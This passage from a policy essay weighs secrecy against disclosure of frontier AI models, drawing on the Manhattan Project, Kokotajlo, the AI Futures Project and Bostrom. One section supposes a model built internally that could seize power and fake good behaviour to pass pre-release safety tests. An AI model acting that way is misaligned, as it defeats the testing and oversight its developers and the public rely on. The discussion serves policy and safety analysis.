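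Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who hunted for government waste, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more about the project. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of costs and suggested that a few members "of outstanding discretion" visit the main sites. Engel and some colleagues later went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with President Truman's approval. As a senator, Truman had led a committee that the War Department barred from the project's site in Washington State. He learned what the project was for only after becoming president in April 1945.

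Kokotajlo is therefore right about nearly all of Congress, but its leaders had known of the atomic bomb project for about 18 months when Hiroshima was bombed. His point about funding is also too simple. Officials worried about getting money without losing secrecy, but the legislators who knew of the project helped them get it. Nobody can know how the whole Congress would have voted.

His claim about the Soviet Union is better supported. Steven Aftergood (2014), who studies government secrecy, notes that the Manhattan Project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. They did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, from giving Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, also passed on information about its design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American one,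 and historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Stalin's scientists knew far more about how the bomb worked than anyone in Congress did. Secrecy still had some value, as there is no sign that Germany or Japan obtained the design.

The comparison is weaker for competing private companies. Secrecy is easier for an AI company in one respect, because it can spend its investors' money without telling any legislators, whereas the War Department depended on Congress for money. But secrecy is harder in other respects. Companies want to impress investors and customers, and they operate without wartime censorship. Staff also move between companies, and one company's announcement can prompt another to publish.

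The biggest difference is in what rivals already know. China may have spies inside American AI companies, as Kokotajlo assumes, but American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. A disclosure could therefore give an American competitor a lot of new information even if Chinese intelligence already knew most of it. About four months after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. DeepSeek may have started work before o1's release, but the timing suggests that seeing a method work can help others follow.

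### Delaying release without delaying development

A year after Kokotajlo's essay, governments and companies were holding back models, citing safety. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that this may do more harm than good. The piece is a personal view, which its author calls tentative and less polished than usual.

Suppose a company internally uses one model to design a successor that would be capable enough to seize power if released. The successor's goals depend heavily on the model that built it, so the decisive step happens inside the company, and a safety test just before release comes too late. By then the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, and competition will be pushing the company to release it.

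If officials or executives respond to a worrying model by delaying its release, but staff keep using it for research, that risky use continues. The gap between the company's internal models and those available to the public also widens, because only the internal models keep improving.

While a company keeps its best model unreleased, fewer people learn from experience what AI can do, so society has less time to adapt. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models. The company alone benefits from its best system, which concentrates power. A limited release to partners, like Project Glasswing, probably misses most of the benefits of a public one, according to the post.

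The post advises against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. It recommends that companies release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research. It acknowledges that developers learn how a model behaves partly by using it, but favors starting with lower-stakes work over building the next model.

Using Mythos Preview as an example, the post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic's conduct fits the pattern, since its own staff went on using the model while the public could not. But attacks on hospitals or banks could do serious harm without causing a global catastrophe, and a release in February would have given attackers the model before maintainers could fix the flaws it found. The case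 is stronger for a shorter delay, or for limiting what Anthropic could do with the model during the delay.

The post also raises the concern that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and liability proposals could delay release without making internal use safer. This concern is probably overstated for SB 53. The report it requires at release resembles the system cards that leading companies already publish, so the extra delay should be small, and the law also requires confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The post is "far from confident" that such policies do net harm, and acknowledges that delaying releases could turn out to be a step toward delaying development.

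In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its Plan A would have the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, with what it calls "total research transparency". According to Planned Obsolescence, everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could see and run the same experiments, although the weights would stay secure. Outsiders could then check directly whether a company was following a rule, instead of sending questionnaires. But companies would lose most of their valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead. The METR staff member admires the plan but expects to have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

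### Telling the public and giving it access

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), had already distinguished several kinds of openness. He thought companies should be open about safety methods, and generally about their goals. He considered it riskier to publish source code and scientific methods, because that would make the race between competitors closer. A developer that needed six more months to make an otherwise finished system safe could wait if it had a large lead, but with a rival close behind, waiting would mean losing first place to someone less careful. A close race would also discourage companies from using safeguards that made their systems slower.

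In Bostrom's analysis, openness about capabilities would help society prepare and help governments see when to intervene, but it might also intensify the race. He suggested that outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system is capable but much less on whether it is safe, and so can more easily fool themselves about safety. That supports Kokotajlo's case for involving outside researchers, which companies could do without publishing their code.

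Kokotajlo's main reply about rivals is that they are already going as fast as they can. This can't be entirely right, because a company can change direction even if it can't speed up. A published score shows that a better result is possible, and may help a rival raise money or choose what to try. Access to the model reveals more, and also lets competitors use it for their own research or train their models on its answers (distillation). Companies can try to block these uses, as Anthropic has begun to do. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that faster AI research by others is plausibly the biggest downside of release, but guesses that the benefits are larger.

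Misuse, too, mostly requires access to a model, not just knowledge of what it can do. A criminal who reads that a model can find software flaws, for example, can't use it to find any without access. The encryption findings are an exception, because even naming the affected algorithm could help an attacker. AI Futures Project concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because defenders also need practice with new models and a sudden jump in public capabilities could catch them unprepared. It thinks biological weapons may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that companies can block dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders than blocking cyber requests would cause.

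Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would pose less risk than millions of customers because a company could check who they were and watch how they used the model. "Helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, would be harder to share because a researcher testing for danger may type exactly what an attacker would. One answer suggested in the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is to limit how much each researcher can use the model and have people audit about one transcript in a thousand.

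Whether a model gets stolen depends more on how well its developer protects it than on whether the public knows about it. Outsiders can use a model without receiving its weights. Announcing a strong model might show thieves where to look, but a capable spy agency would probably be looking already. According to AI Frontiers, the research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for frontier AI, the highest of which should withstand the world's most capable attackers. In 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with the second level. Keeping a model secret would not make a company at that level safe from a foreign government.

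The objection that applies most directly to disclosure is that it may alarm the public. AI Frontiers warns that an AI accident could lead to crippling regulation, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But that regulation followed accidents, not disclosures, and secrecy made Chernobyl worse. The Soviet government admitted the disaster only after Sweden had detected the radiation. A company that discloses a problem early may frighten people, but if they learn of it from a leak, they will also wonder what else the company has hidden. Alarm can also be justified. If voters would want to stop a project once they understood it, that is a poor reason to hide it from them.

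Disclosure can change officials' minds even when they can't use the model. A few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while the model was still not public, Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* described the shock of realising that the state, including its national security agencies, would have a major role in AI. The announcement was enough to prompt discussion of that role, but checking Anthropic's claims or finding faults the company had missed requires access to the model. A few thousand vetted researchers could have that access without a public release.

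Disclosing a model's capabilities would do little to spread the advantages of using it. A small business that reads about an unreleased model still can't use it to compete with the company that owns it, and a hospital can't use it to find flaws in its own software. Public release does more to spread these advantages, but only if the company isn't already using a much better model internally.
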